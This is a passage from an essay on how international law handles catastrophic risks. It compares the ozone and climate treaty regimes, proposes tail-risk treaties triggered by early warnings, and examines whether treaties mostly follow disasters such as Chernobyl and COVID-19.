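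Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), judged how "hard" a law is by how binding and precise it is and how much power states delegate to courts or other bodies to apply it. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it takes longer to negotiate and restricts governments more. Softer law lets governments start cooperating while they are still learning about a problem. A treaty of principles is binding but soft on precision and delegation. Abbott and Snidal thought soft arrangements could become harder over time, though nothing guarantees it.

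### Four strict members or ten loose ones

Another invented example shows what is at stake. Ten states each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. A strict treaty binds four of them and cuts their risk by 60%. A loose treaty binds all ten and cuts their risk by 5%. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is:

- No treaty: 1 − 0.99^10 = about 9.6%
- Strict treaty: 1 − (0.996^4 × 0.99^6) = about 7.3%
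- Loose treaty: 1 − 0.9905^10 = about 9.1%

The loose treaty would have to cut every state's risk by about 24% to do as well as the strict one. But under the strict treaty, companies and scientists can move dangerous work out of the four member states. If that raises the risk in each of the other six states from 1% to 1.4%, the total returns to about 9.6%, the same as without a treaty.

The example also assumes that all ten states are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that each of the four members has a 2% risk and each of the six outsiders has a risk of a third of 1%. The total without a treaty is again about 9.6%, but the strict treaty now reduces it to about 5.1%. A treaty between the two largest nuclear powers could therefore reduce risk more than a treaty among a hundred states without nuclear weapons.

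The loose treaty becomes the better choice if its members later tighten it enough. Ozone and climate change are the best-known tests of whether they do. In both cases governments began with a framework convention, which sets aims and principles, provides for meetings, and leaves specific duties to later protocols.

### How the ozone treaties grew

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments could not agree on limits, so in March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which obliged members to take "appropriate measures" against harm from ozone loss and to cooperate on research but did not restrict any chemicals.

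The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, with signatures from 24 states and the European Community. Industrial countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used only small amounts had ten more years to comply.

The Vienna Convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, so its binding principles cannot have obliged anybody to negotiate the protocol. The process around the convention was the useful part. When governments adopted the convention, they also asked the UN Environment Programme to convene talks on a protocol, and those talks gave diplomats and scientists a place to meet when British researchers reported in May 1985 that they had found severe ozone loss over Antarctica.

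The protocol made it expensive to stay out by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to stop exporting to them. Countries that stayed out would therefore lose customers for the CFCs they made or suppliers of those they bought. In their chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Rhodes and Kemp attribute the recovery of the ozone layer largely to these trade limits and to the protocol's enforcement procedure. The protocol also protected its first members from bearing the costs alone, because it could take effect only after at least 11 states had joined that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals.

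Trade limits did not persuade China and India, which wanted help paying for substitutes. In 1990 the members decided in London to set up a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of developing countries. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

The members also gave themselves an unusual power to tighten the rules. Under Article 2.9, if consensus fails, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for a chemical the protocol already controls. That majority must now include a majority of the developing members and a majority of the others. The new schedule binds every member after six months, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 the members used this procedure to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. They have always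 agreed without voting, but a government that wants to block a change knows it could be outvoted.

By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol. Its members have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without CFC regulation and found that about two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

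Some of these cuts might have happened without the treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1997 that by 1989 many countries had reduced their CFC emissions more than the protocol then required. Downs and his colleagues warned about this pattern. The objection is a good one for the 1987 text, but weaker for the later phase-outs and for the entry of China and India once the fund existed.

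The regime also filled a gap that its founders had not had in mind. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, members agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, the substitutes for CFCs. These substitutes are harmless to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

### The same start, with a different result

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, began with stronger principles and many more members than the Vienna Convention. It aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" and gives industrial countries the main responsibility for acting first. It called on them to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 but did not clearly oblige them to do so, and American emissions rose by more than 10% over the decade.

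The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrial countries, with an average cut of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012, and none for developing countries. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30% of it. Before the protocol was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited industrial countries' emissions but not those of developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada expected to miss its target and withdrew before it could face the penalty.

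Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully had met their targets, nine of them by buying credits from abroad. Some formerly communist countries had met their targets before they signed, because their industries had collapsed. Meanwhile, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

Kyoto also provides evidence that harmful activity can move, as in the invented example. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that the protocol had reduced emissions inside countries with targets by about 7%, but had not reduced emissions from producing what those countries consumed, because they imported more goods whose production released carbon elsewhere.

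In 2012, governments agreed on an amendment that set a second round of Kyoto targets, for the years up to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took on no targets, and members were so slow to ratify the amendment that it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

States accepted weaker obligations in the Paris Agreement of 2015 to gain more members. Every five years, each member must submit a plan to limit its emissions, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty under the agreement to reach it. Members have struggled even to submit plans on time. About 95% missed the February 2025 deadline, although many submitted theirs later that year. UNEP's Emissions Gap Report 2025 projects warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments carry out their plans in full, compared with the 3 to 3.5°C projected when states adopted the agreement. Nobody knows how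 much of the improvement is due to the agreement and how much to the falling price of solar panels and batteries.

| | Ozone | Climate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework and first protocol | 1985 and 1987 | 1992 and 1997 |
| Who has to cut | Every member, with more time for developing countries | Under Kyoto, industrial countries only. Under Paris, every member chooses its own target |
| Cost of staying outside | Loss of trade with members in the controlled chemicals | None under the treaties |
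| Help for poorer members | A fund that pays the agreed extra costs | Several funds that cover a small part of the costs |
| How members tighten the rules | Two-thirds vote, binding without ratification | Consensus, or separate national decisions |
| Result so far | About 99% of the controlled chemicals gone | Fossil carbon dioxide emissions more than 60% above 1990 |

### What made the difference

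Costs explain much more of the difference between the ozone and climate outcomes than the form of the two founding treaties does, since both treaties consisted of principles and meetings. A small number of companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the energy in every large economy.

In 2007, Cass Sunstein compared the Montreal and Kyoto protocols using American estimates. Montreal would cost the United States about $21 billion, but cutting CFCs would bring the country over $1.3 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. The climate figures come from old models that probably understated the damage from warming, but they show how the choice looked in Washington. The United States had a reason to lead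 on ozone whatever other countries did, so ozone was an easier problem than the one facing Barrett's ten states.

Costs are only part of the explanation, because the ozone negotiators also changed the incentives of countries that gained less. Climate negotiators had fewer ways to do this, since a ban on trade in everything made with fossil fuels would affect nearly every industry, not just one as with CFCs. The European Union has tried a narrower trade measure since January 2026, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. But it adopted the charge alone, outside the climate treaties, and several trading partners have objected.

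The rules for changing the treaties also matter. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules for their main decisions, so they decide by consensus, which lets a few oil exporters hold up a text that nearly everyone else supports.

Broad membership has not protected the 1992 convention's principles. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the convention, although its loose duties had required little of the country.

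The ozone case offers some support for the neighbour's short treaty on laboratories. It is also a reason to include trade limits, a fund for safer facilities and majority voting on technical standards, or at least a timetable for negotiating them. Trade limits could have some effect because advanced laboratories need specialised equipment, synthetic DNA and enzymes. If the main exporters joined the treaty, they could refuse to supply high-risk laboratories in countries outside it. But the limits would be ineffective if a major exporter stayed out, and a wealthy state could learn to make the supplies itself.

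### Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies

Wilson wanted a treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI to impose strict controls from the start. It would create an expert body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives, with powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The body could require permits, set laboratory rules, ban a technology and make violators pay even if no harm had occurred. High-risk laboratories would have to register internationally and open their records to inspectors. States would have to limit the number of such laboratories to what regulators could effectively supervise, and would be liable for serious damage if they failed to regulate them.

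Wilson wanted a strong version of precaution, under which duties would begin once the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level. All members would then have to take the same measures, and anyone who wanted to continue the work would have to rebut the concern.

He recognises that nobody will ever be able to estimate the probability of some dangers. The experts could then require states to guard against the worst case if the cost was modest and did not take money from other crucial investments. They could also restrict the work until its supporters had shown that any harm would fall short of a global catastrophe. For example, nobody could make certain highly lethal viruses until experts had shown that a vaccine could prevent deaths on a global scale.

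The trigger is the best part of this design because governments don't have to regulate every imaginable danger, and a specialist body, rather than a court years later, decides when a warning is serious. The vaccine rule is harder to defend because it could block some of the research needed to prepare a vaccine. It would work better if the experts could allow exceptions in the most secure laboratories.

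Wilson's comparison with the Montreal Protocol is weaker than it looks. He would let members add new technologies or change the treaty for everyone by a simple or two-thirds majority. Article 2.9 of the Protocol only lets members adjust the schedule for chemicals already on the list. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A government joining Wilson's treaty would therefore know much less about what it might have to give up than one joining the Protocol did, because the rules could cover technologies that nobody had invented yet. Letting a majority of members overrule the experts gives governments some protection, but it would not help a state in the minority.

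The larger problem is membership. Wilson argues for common rules by giving reasons the world needs every state in the treaty. A state with a promising industry could agree and still prefer to stay out while others join. His proposal penalizes members that break the rules, but it has nothing like the ozone regime's limits on trade with countries that never join. It scores high on all three of Abbott and Snidal's measures, so it would probably start with few members, and those would be the states that already regulate their laboratories best.

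A treaty can start with few members and still succeed. In 1998 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a treaty can achieve deeper cooperation if committed states write it first and admit others later, because reluctant states then cannot weaken the original rules. In the ten-state example, this works only if the remaining states join before too much risky work has moved to them.

### Duties that begin with a warning

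A tail risk treaty requires less of governments at the start. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an agreement or protocol that activates stronger commitments when early-warning indicators of possible abrupt change reach a trigger. The name refers to the "tail" of a probability distribution, where the unlikely and extreme outcomes lie. For example, governments could agree now on the deeper emission cuts each would make if measurements showed that a major ocean current was close to collapse. They could also agree that a joint fund would then start buying food reserves.

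This should make it easier to attract members, because the expensive duties may never apply and a government that joins early does not know exactly how much it will have to pay. The idea would also fill a gap, since Milkoreit (2023) finds in *Governance of Earth system tipping points* that existing global institutions do not address these risks. But it assumes that a warning will make states cooperate, an assumption researchers have tested in the laboratory.

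Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg gave groups of ten people money they could contribute to a common pool. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, every member suffered a large loss. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that 80% of groups reached the threshold when players knew it was 150 chips. When players knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, 40% of groups avoided the loss. When the range was 140 to 160, none did.

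Hurlstone and colleagues then ran a more realistic version, in which the warning came halfway through. They put 240 people into groups of six, with ten groups in each condition, and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute nothing, $2 or $4. If a group had not reached the threshold by the end, each player lost 90% of their remaining money.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
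| --- | --- |
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | 42% |
| Between $0 and $240, then a vague warning: between $84 and $156 | 38% |
| Between $0 and $240, then a precise warning: between $108 and $132 | 61% |

The vague warning did not help. After the precise one, groups contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than groups without a warning, but the rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $22 per player over the whole game that would have made them completely safe.

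The precise warning in the game was accurate to within 10%, and the vague one to within 30%. Climate scientists cannot yet match the precise warning. One estimate that Hurlstone and colleagues cite puts the danger zone for the large ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about 22% on either side of the midpoint.

The players' pledges were not binding, so the experiment shows what a warning achieves by itself. A tail risk treaty is meant to add duties that governments have accepted beforehand. The modest results are an argument for such duties, but not evidence that governments would honour them when they became burdensome.

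Timing could be a bigger problem than precision. Industrial countries needed about nine years from signing the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, even with substitutes available and the largest producers cooperating. Cuts that begin only when a system is close to its limit could easily come too late. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which about 2°C of warming causes the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would not grow back to its present form even if temperatures returned to today's level. Coral reefs have already passed their tipping point, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025). For dangers like these, a treaty should either set its trigger very early or use it mainly to start relief and protection, and rely on ordinary emission limits for prevention.

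A trigger also needs an instrument to set it off and someone to read that instrument. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* recommends famine warning as a model, because forecasts from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network can automatically release money and supplies. But the network went offline in January 2025 when the United States, which paid for it, froze foreign aid. A treaty could make such a shutdown less likely by sharing the cost of monitoring among its members.

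Governments would have strong reasons to dispute an alarm that cost them money, so the treaty should let a scientific body, or at least a majority of members, declare it. Under a consensus rule, one government could stop every duty from taking effect. For AI, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes exchanging "if-then" plans in advance that reveal both the signal and how decision-makers will turn it into action. Disclosing how decisions will be made would help here too, because a government that has explained beforehand how it will judge the evidence will find it harder to change the test later.

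Members could also leave the treaty when the warning came. Under the landmine ban, a member that gives notice of withdrawal during a war remains bound until the war ends. A tail risk treaty could similarly suspend the right to withdraw once an indicator approached its trigger.

For the influenza laboratory, a near miss would be a better trigger than the first human case in an outbreak, because a contagious virus might spread abroad within days of that case. Governments could agree that if any laboratory worker caught an engineered virus, all members would pause similar experiments until outside experts had found the cause. But this rule would give every laboratory a reason to hide infections, so the treaty would have to protect people who report them. Hospitals and public health agencies would also need to look for cases themselves instead of relying on laboratories to admit them.

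## Does international law advance only after a catastrophe?

The influenza laboratory's neighbour may find few governments willing to spend years negotiating about a leak that has not happened. A leak that killed thousands of people might change their minds. Governments wrote much of the law on war, nuclear accidents and disease within a few years of a disaster, and many international lawyers look to crises to develop their field. If the law advances only after disasters, it is badly suited to dangers that could leave no chance to improve it after they first occur at full scale.

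### What a disaster changes

A disaster gets the attention of heads of government, who can overrule ministries that have blocked an agreement for years. It can also help states agree on what went wrong. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no other country until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. After that, almost everyone saw the case for a duty to report accidents.

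Sometimes a disaster also shifts power. The winners of the Second World War wrote the UN Charter without having to satisfy Germany or Japan, and gave five of their own a veto in the Security Council.

| Event | New law | Adopted | In force | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | UN Charter | June 1945, before the war ended | October 1945 | Nuclear weapons; any way for the Security Council to act against a permanent member |
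| Second World War | Genocide Convention | December 1948, 3 years after the war | January 1951 | Political and social groups |
| Second World War | Geneva Conventions | August 1949, 4 years after the war | October 1950 | Most limits on bombing cities |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement | June 1963, after 8 months | June 1963 | Any limit on weapons |
| Cuban missile crisis | Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963, after 10 months | October 1963 | Underground tests |
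| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | September 1986, after 5 months | October 1986 and February 1987 | Reactor safety standards; compulsory reports of accidents with nuclear weapons |
| SARS, from November 2002 | Revised International Health Regulations | May 2005, after 2½ years | June 2007 | Money for poorer countries to carry them out; an explicit duty to share virus samples |
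| COVID-19, from December 2019 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | May 2025, after nearly 5½ years | Not yet | The detailed rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines |

The gaps in the last column often follow the interests of whoever was powerful at the time. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, but they contain little about air raids on cities, which had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. The winning side had carried out the largest raids. States did not agree on detailed rules for bombing until 1977. But the Charter omits nuclear weapons simply because delegates signed it about three weeks before the first nuclear test.

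The agreements of 1963 are the most encouraging examples, because they followed a near miss. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to send, decode and translate, so the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed the same year as the link was agreed, ended most radioactive fallout from testing, but it did not slow the arms race much, and well over a thousand underground tests followed.

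### The drafts that were already waiting

The dates in the table make the disasters look more important than they were, because in most cases somebody had already drafted part of the law. In 1933 the Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin proposed making the destruction of ethnic, religious and social groups an international crime. A Red Cross conference approved a draft treaty on civilians in enemy hands in 1934, and governments were due to discuss it in 1940, but by then many were at war. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. They could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, so the ban they agreed on in 1963 left those explosions legal.

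Governments were able to adopt the Chernobyl conventions within five months of the accident because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on emergency help in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Experts turned these into two treaties in about four weeks. The World Health Assembly had asked for a revision of the health regulations in 1995 because the old text required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS appeared seven years later and gave governments a reason to complete the revision.

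The Pandemic Agreement took the longest of the laws that followed a single emergency, and its negotiators had no draft when talks began in December 2021. Other things also slowed them, but the pattern suggests that a disaster makes governments readier to accept an existing text than to write a new one quickly. The laboratory's neighbour could therefore usefully prepare a detailed treaty now, even if nobody is willing to sign it yet.

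### Learning the wrong lesson

Lawyers may also misread the crisis they are learning from, as Hilary Charlesworth argued in *International Law: A Discipline of Crisis* (2002). She looked at what international lawyers wrote about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. NATO said it was protecting ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, but the Security Council had not authorised the bombing. Some scholars saw it as evidence for a new right of humanitarian intervention. Others called it illegal, though one of them still hoped it would lead to better rules.

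Charlesworth complained that both sides took a simple version of events for granted. Many lawyers treated Serbia's rejection of a peace plan as proof that diplomacy had failed. But the plan would have given NATO troops freedom of movement throughout Yugoslavia, and few lawyers considered the counter-proposal that the Serbian parliament made just before the bombing. Their accounts also started too late, leaving out how an earlier piece of international lawmaking, the 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia, had helped to cause the crisis by strengthening the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, and keeping Kosovo off the agenda.

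Charlesworth wrote that each new intervention prompts a wave of articles that hardly build on earlier work. The debate narrows to a choice between acting and doing nothing, which leaves out why "acting" should mean bombing from 20,000 feet. Lawyers also neglect harms that never become crises. While they argued about Kosovo, 1.2 billion people were living on less than a dollar a day. She proposed an "international law of everyday life" that would deal with poverty, disease and violence against women, and take account of the people interventions are supposed to help. *From crisis to epoch*, a lecture published 22 years later, accepts much of her criticism and takes up her call to widen the inquiry.

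Her evidence concerns how scholars wrote about one war, so it can't show how governments usually make treaties. She also acknowledges that crises are not the only source of new law. But the Chernobyl conventions support her point about narrow lessons. They addressed Soviet secrecy, which had angered other governments, but not reactor design. Governments did not adopt a treaty on nuclear safety until 1994, and it still lets each country set its own standards, subject to review by the other members.

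Her point about slow harms also has recent support. Drought affected about one person in four in 2022 and 2023. In August 2026, after two years of talks, members of the UN desertification convention again failed to agree on a framework to help countries plan for droughts instead of reacting to them (Down To Earth, *Combat desertification COP17*, 2026). The United States led a small group that opposed even a voluntary version, arguing that drought was a domestic or regional matter. A campaigner at the meeting said he had wrongly expected worsening droughts to force governments to act.

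Slow harms sometimes produce treaties, but this can take decades. In 1956, doctors in the Japanese town of Minamata identified a disease that turned out to be mercury poisoning from a chemical factory. Governments adopted the Minamata Convention on Mercury in 2013, 57 years later.

A sudden disaster can also be part of a slower one. De Vido (2020), in *A Quest for an Eco-centric Approach to International Law*, sees COVID-19 as an unprecedented occasion to rethink the law, but regards pandemics as the tip of a long process of environmental destruction. On this view, a treaty that only speeds up the response to outbreaks would leave much of their cause unaddressed.

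Charlesworth's alternative would probably help with some catastrophic risks, since better clinics and less hunger make societies less vulnerable to any shock. It is less useful for a danger like the influenza experiment, which people would not notice in everyday life and which would not be a crisis until a pandemic started.

### COVID-19 and an agreement nobody can sign

COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as SARS but produced a treaty more slowly. Governments agreed that the world had been unprepared but disagreed about the main failure. Poorer countries objected that rich ones had bought up the vaccines, while richer countries wanted faster access to new pathogens and their genetic sequences.

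The origin of COVID-19 is still unknown. In June 2025 a group of scientists advising WHO said that it could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not supplied the data it had asked for. If investigators had traced the virus to a laboratory as certainly as the Chernobyl fallout was traced to a reactor, a country seeking inspections of a neighbour's influenza laboratory would probably find it much easier to start talks.

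The Pandemic Agreement is meant to settle the dispute over vaccines with a bargain. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their sequence data, and participating manufacturers would give WHO a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments to distribute. During a pandemic, the target is 20% of production, with at least half of that donated. Governments left the details to a later annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". They cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

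Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then have no guarantee of receiving vaccines made with data they shared, because nobody could tell which company had used it.

Even the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" was still unsettled in September. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reproduces a draft with a note about possibly excluding influenza viruses for some purposes. Influenza has had its own non-binding sharing arrangement since 2011. Governments created it after Indonesia, expecting to be unable to afford the resulting vaccines, stopped sending bird flu samples abroad.

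A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, though WHO reported significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. In December 2026, seven years after the first cases of COVID-19, the agreement therefore has no signatures or ratifications.

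The 2024 amendments to the health regulations took effect much sooner, in September 2025, because such amendments bind every WHO member that does not opt out in time. The new treaty has no such rule, and public attention has not lasted as long as the negotiations. In September 2026 a special UN meeting on pandemics failed to agree on a declaration, even though Ebola was spreading in Congo. ETV Bharat's *UN Tries To Build Momentum On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) describes a gathering more interested in wars, natural disasters and AI than in pandemics. The president of the General Assembly said of COVID-19 that it is sometimes easier "to pretend that it never happened".

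### Bans that came first

Governments have occasionally banned something before it did much harm. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, which no state had yet done. It does not ban missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, or conventional weapons in orbit.

In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject in 1986, and the Red Cross had brought together eye doctors and weapons experts to describe the injuries. Several countries were developing such lasers, but no army had used them on a large scale. The protocol took effect in July 1998. It does not cover blindness as a side effect of lasers that armies use for other purposes, such as measuring distances.

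Both bans show that law can come before a catastrophe. However, the governments that accepted them gave up fairly little. Bombs in orbit would have been harder to control than missiles on the ground, and armies had other ways to disable an enemy soldier. The bans did not cover the uses that powerful states valued more.

The same convention has struggled with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, its members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a stronger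 decision (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). The military value of autonomous weapons is probably the main reason they have been harder to restrict than blinding lasers, though the injuries from lasers were also easier to picture.

### Disasters that changed little

A large death toll is not enough to produce a treaty. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people. The next international sanitary convention, in 1926, added smallpox and typhus to the diseases it covered, but not influenza.

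In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The United States and India passed national laws in response in 1986, but no treaty on hazardous factories followed quickly. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents in 1993, and only about 20 countries have joined it.

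A fire at a Swiss chemical warehouse in November 1986 killed nobody, but it poisoned the Rhine all the way to the Netherlands. The fire helped lead to a European convention on industrial accidents in 1992, which has about twice as many members. The gas at Bhopal stayed in one country, so other governments had less reason to think they needed protection from their neighbours. Chernobyl's fallout crossed many borders within days, as an escaped influenza virus would.

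Many disasters have changed no treaty. More than 350 disasters linked to natural hazards occurred in 2025 alone, according to the Red Cross federation's figures in Crónica's *Cruz Roja y astronautas exigen pacto global para personas ante catástrofes naturales* (2026). Anyone who studies only famous treaties and the disasters behind them will overestimate how often disasters produce law.

### Why the survivors' record misleads

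None of the disasters in the table was a global catastrophe by the 10% standard. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues put COVID-19 deaths at around 0.1% of humanity and note that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times worse. Drawing on a survey of experts, they identified 10 of the 302 hazards on a UN list as able to escalate that far. They argue that governments have built their systems for events of known frequency and manageable severity, and that these systems are unfit for the worst cases.

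The historical record is also biased, because only survivors can write it. Suppose a technology can cause both accidents that kill a few people and accidents that kill everyone. If the small accidents are 99 times as common, there is a 99% chance that one comes first, but if the two kinds are equally common, the chance is only 50%. In the second case, about 50 out of 100 worlds would get a warning and have time to draft a treaty. Historians in those worlds might all conclude that a warning always comes before an accident that kills everyone, because nobody in the other 50 would survive to record otherwise.

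Nuclear power is probably closer to the first case, because reactors can fail in many small ways. A virus engineered to spread easily could be closer to the second. If it leaves the laboratory, one infected technician taking a train may make the difference between a local outbreak and a pandemic.

A warning is useful only if people recognise it, and they may have missed one in 1977, when an influenza strain that had vanished about 20 years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Its genes had hardly changed, so many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody proved this at the time, and no treaty on laboratory safety followed.

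Even a recognised warning has to come early enough for governments to agree on new rules before the larger disaster. They agreed on the Chernobyl conventions within months, but if the next danger leaves as much room for dispute as COVID-19 did, they could still be negotiating when that disaster happens.

### Would states still exist?

If a catastrophe killed a large part of humanity without ending it, the survivors would inherit the existing law, along with some 200 states and their debts, borders and treaties. Under the usual test, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a new state must have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. An existing state does not automatically cease to exist when it loses one of these. Somalia stayed in the United Nations even though it had no working national government for most of the 1990s.

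Rising seas have recently made governments state this more clearly. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ said that a state would not necessarily cease to exist if it lost one of its elements. The General Assembly adopted the same position unanimously on 24 September 2026 (The Straits Times' *UN approves resolution on dealing with rising sea levels*). Down To Earth's *UN adopts first declaration on sea level rise* (2026) adds that island countries may keep their rights over the surrounding ocean as their coasts recede. This is also a case of governments agreeing on a legal question before the worst had happened, but the declaration is not binding and came 37 years after small islands began campaigning on rising seas in 1989.

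The declaration deals with people who survive the loss of their land. A nuclear war or a pandemic would instead leave the land without its people and perhaps without a government. A country that lost half its population would almost certainly still be a state. Nobody has settled what would happen to a country with no survivors, or whether its neighbours could lawfully claim the land.

A missing government could also make it impossible to reform the United Nations. Charter amendments need ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so if one of them no longer had anybody able to ratify, the others could not lawfully amend the Charter, even to replace the missing member.

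After a worldwide disaster, many legal duties would remain in force, but states would not carry them out. The law of state responsibility excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes compliance materially impossible. A government that could not run its ports, for example, would not be at fault for failing to inspect ships. Many governments could truthfully claim this excuse.

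### Who would have to help?

No general rule of international law obliges an unharmed state to help one struck by disaster. Under the assistance convention that followed Chernobyl, a state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and say so, but it may refuse. Trade law also allows a WTO member to restrict food exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage at home. In 2022, members agreed not to apply such restrictions to food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid, but those purchases are only a small part of the world's food trade. If a volcanic eruption ruined harvests everywhere, exporting countries could lawfully keep their grain even while importing countries starved.

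Dylan Winder of the Red Cross federation often points out that treaties protect astronauts in distress, but no comprehensive treaty helps a country whose city has flooded. Governments are now negotiating one. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2007, a year before Myanmar's military rulers held up foreign aid after a cyclone that killed more than 100,000 people. The Commission finished 18 draft articles in 2016. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly did not decide until December 2024 to turn them into a binding instrument, with a deadline of the end of 2027. No single disaster pushed the draft forward during those eight years.

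The draft would require a government to seek outside help when a disaster clearly exceeds its own capacity, and would forbid it to refuse help arbitrarily. Other states would have to consider requests promptly but would have no duty to help. Winder expects the treaty to get relief workers and supplies through customs faster. Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific needs disaster displacement included in treaty* (2026) criticises the draft for saying almost nothing about people who have to leave their homes. The draft mentions mass displacement only in its definition of a disaster, and some governments have proposed deleting that mention.

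The final conference is due to run from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary. The United Nations has announced that it will not hold the conference in Manila as planned and will name another location later.

Faster customs clearance would save lives after a flood or an earthquake. But these rules are written for disasters in which other countries have rescue teams and food to spare, and in a global catastrophe every government might be asking for help at once. The draft also does not apply where the law of armed conflict governs the relief effort, so it would add little to the Geneva Conventions in countries still fighting a nuclear war.

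For risks on that scale, the draft's most valuable provision is Article 9, which applies before a disaster. It would require each state to reduce the risk of disasters, including through legislation, risk assessments and early warning systems. The Commission's definition of a disaster covers human-made events as well as natural ones. If governments keep both provisions, the influenza laboratory's home state could join the treaty to get help with floods and would then also be bound to reduce the risk of a catastrophic leak.

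## Can international law protect anything for its own sake, apart from human interests?

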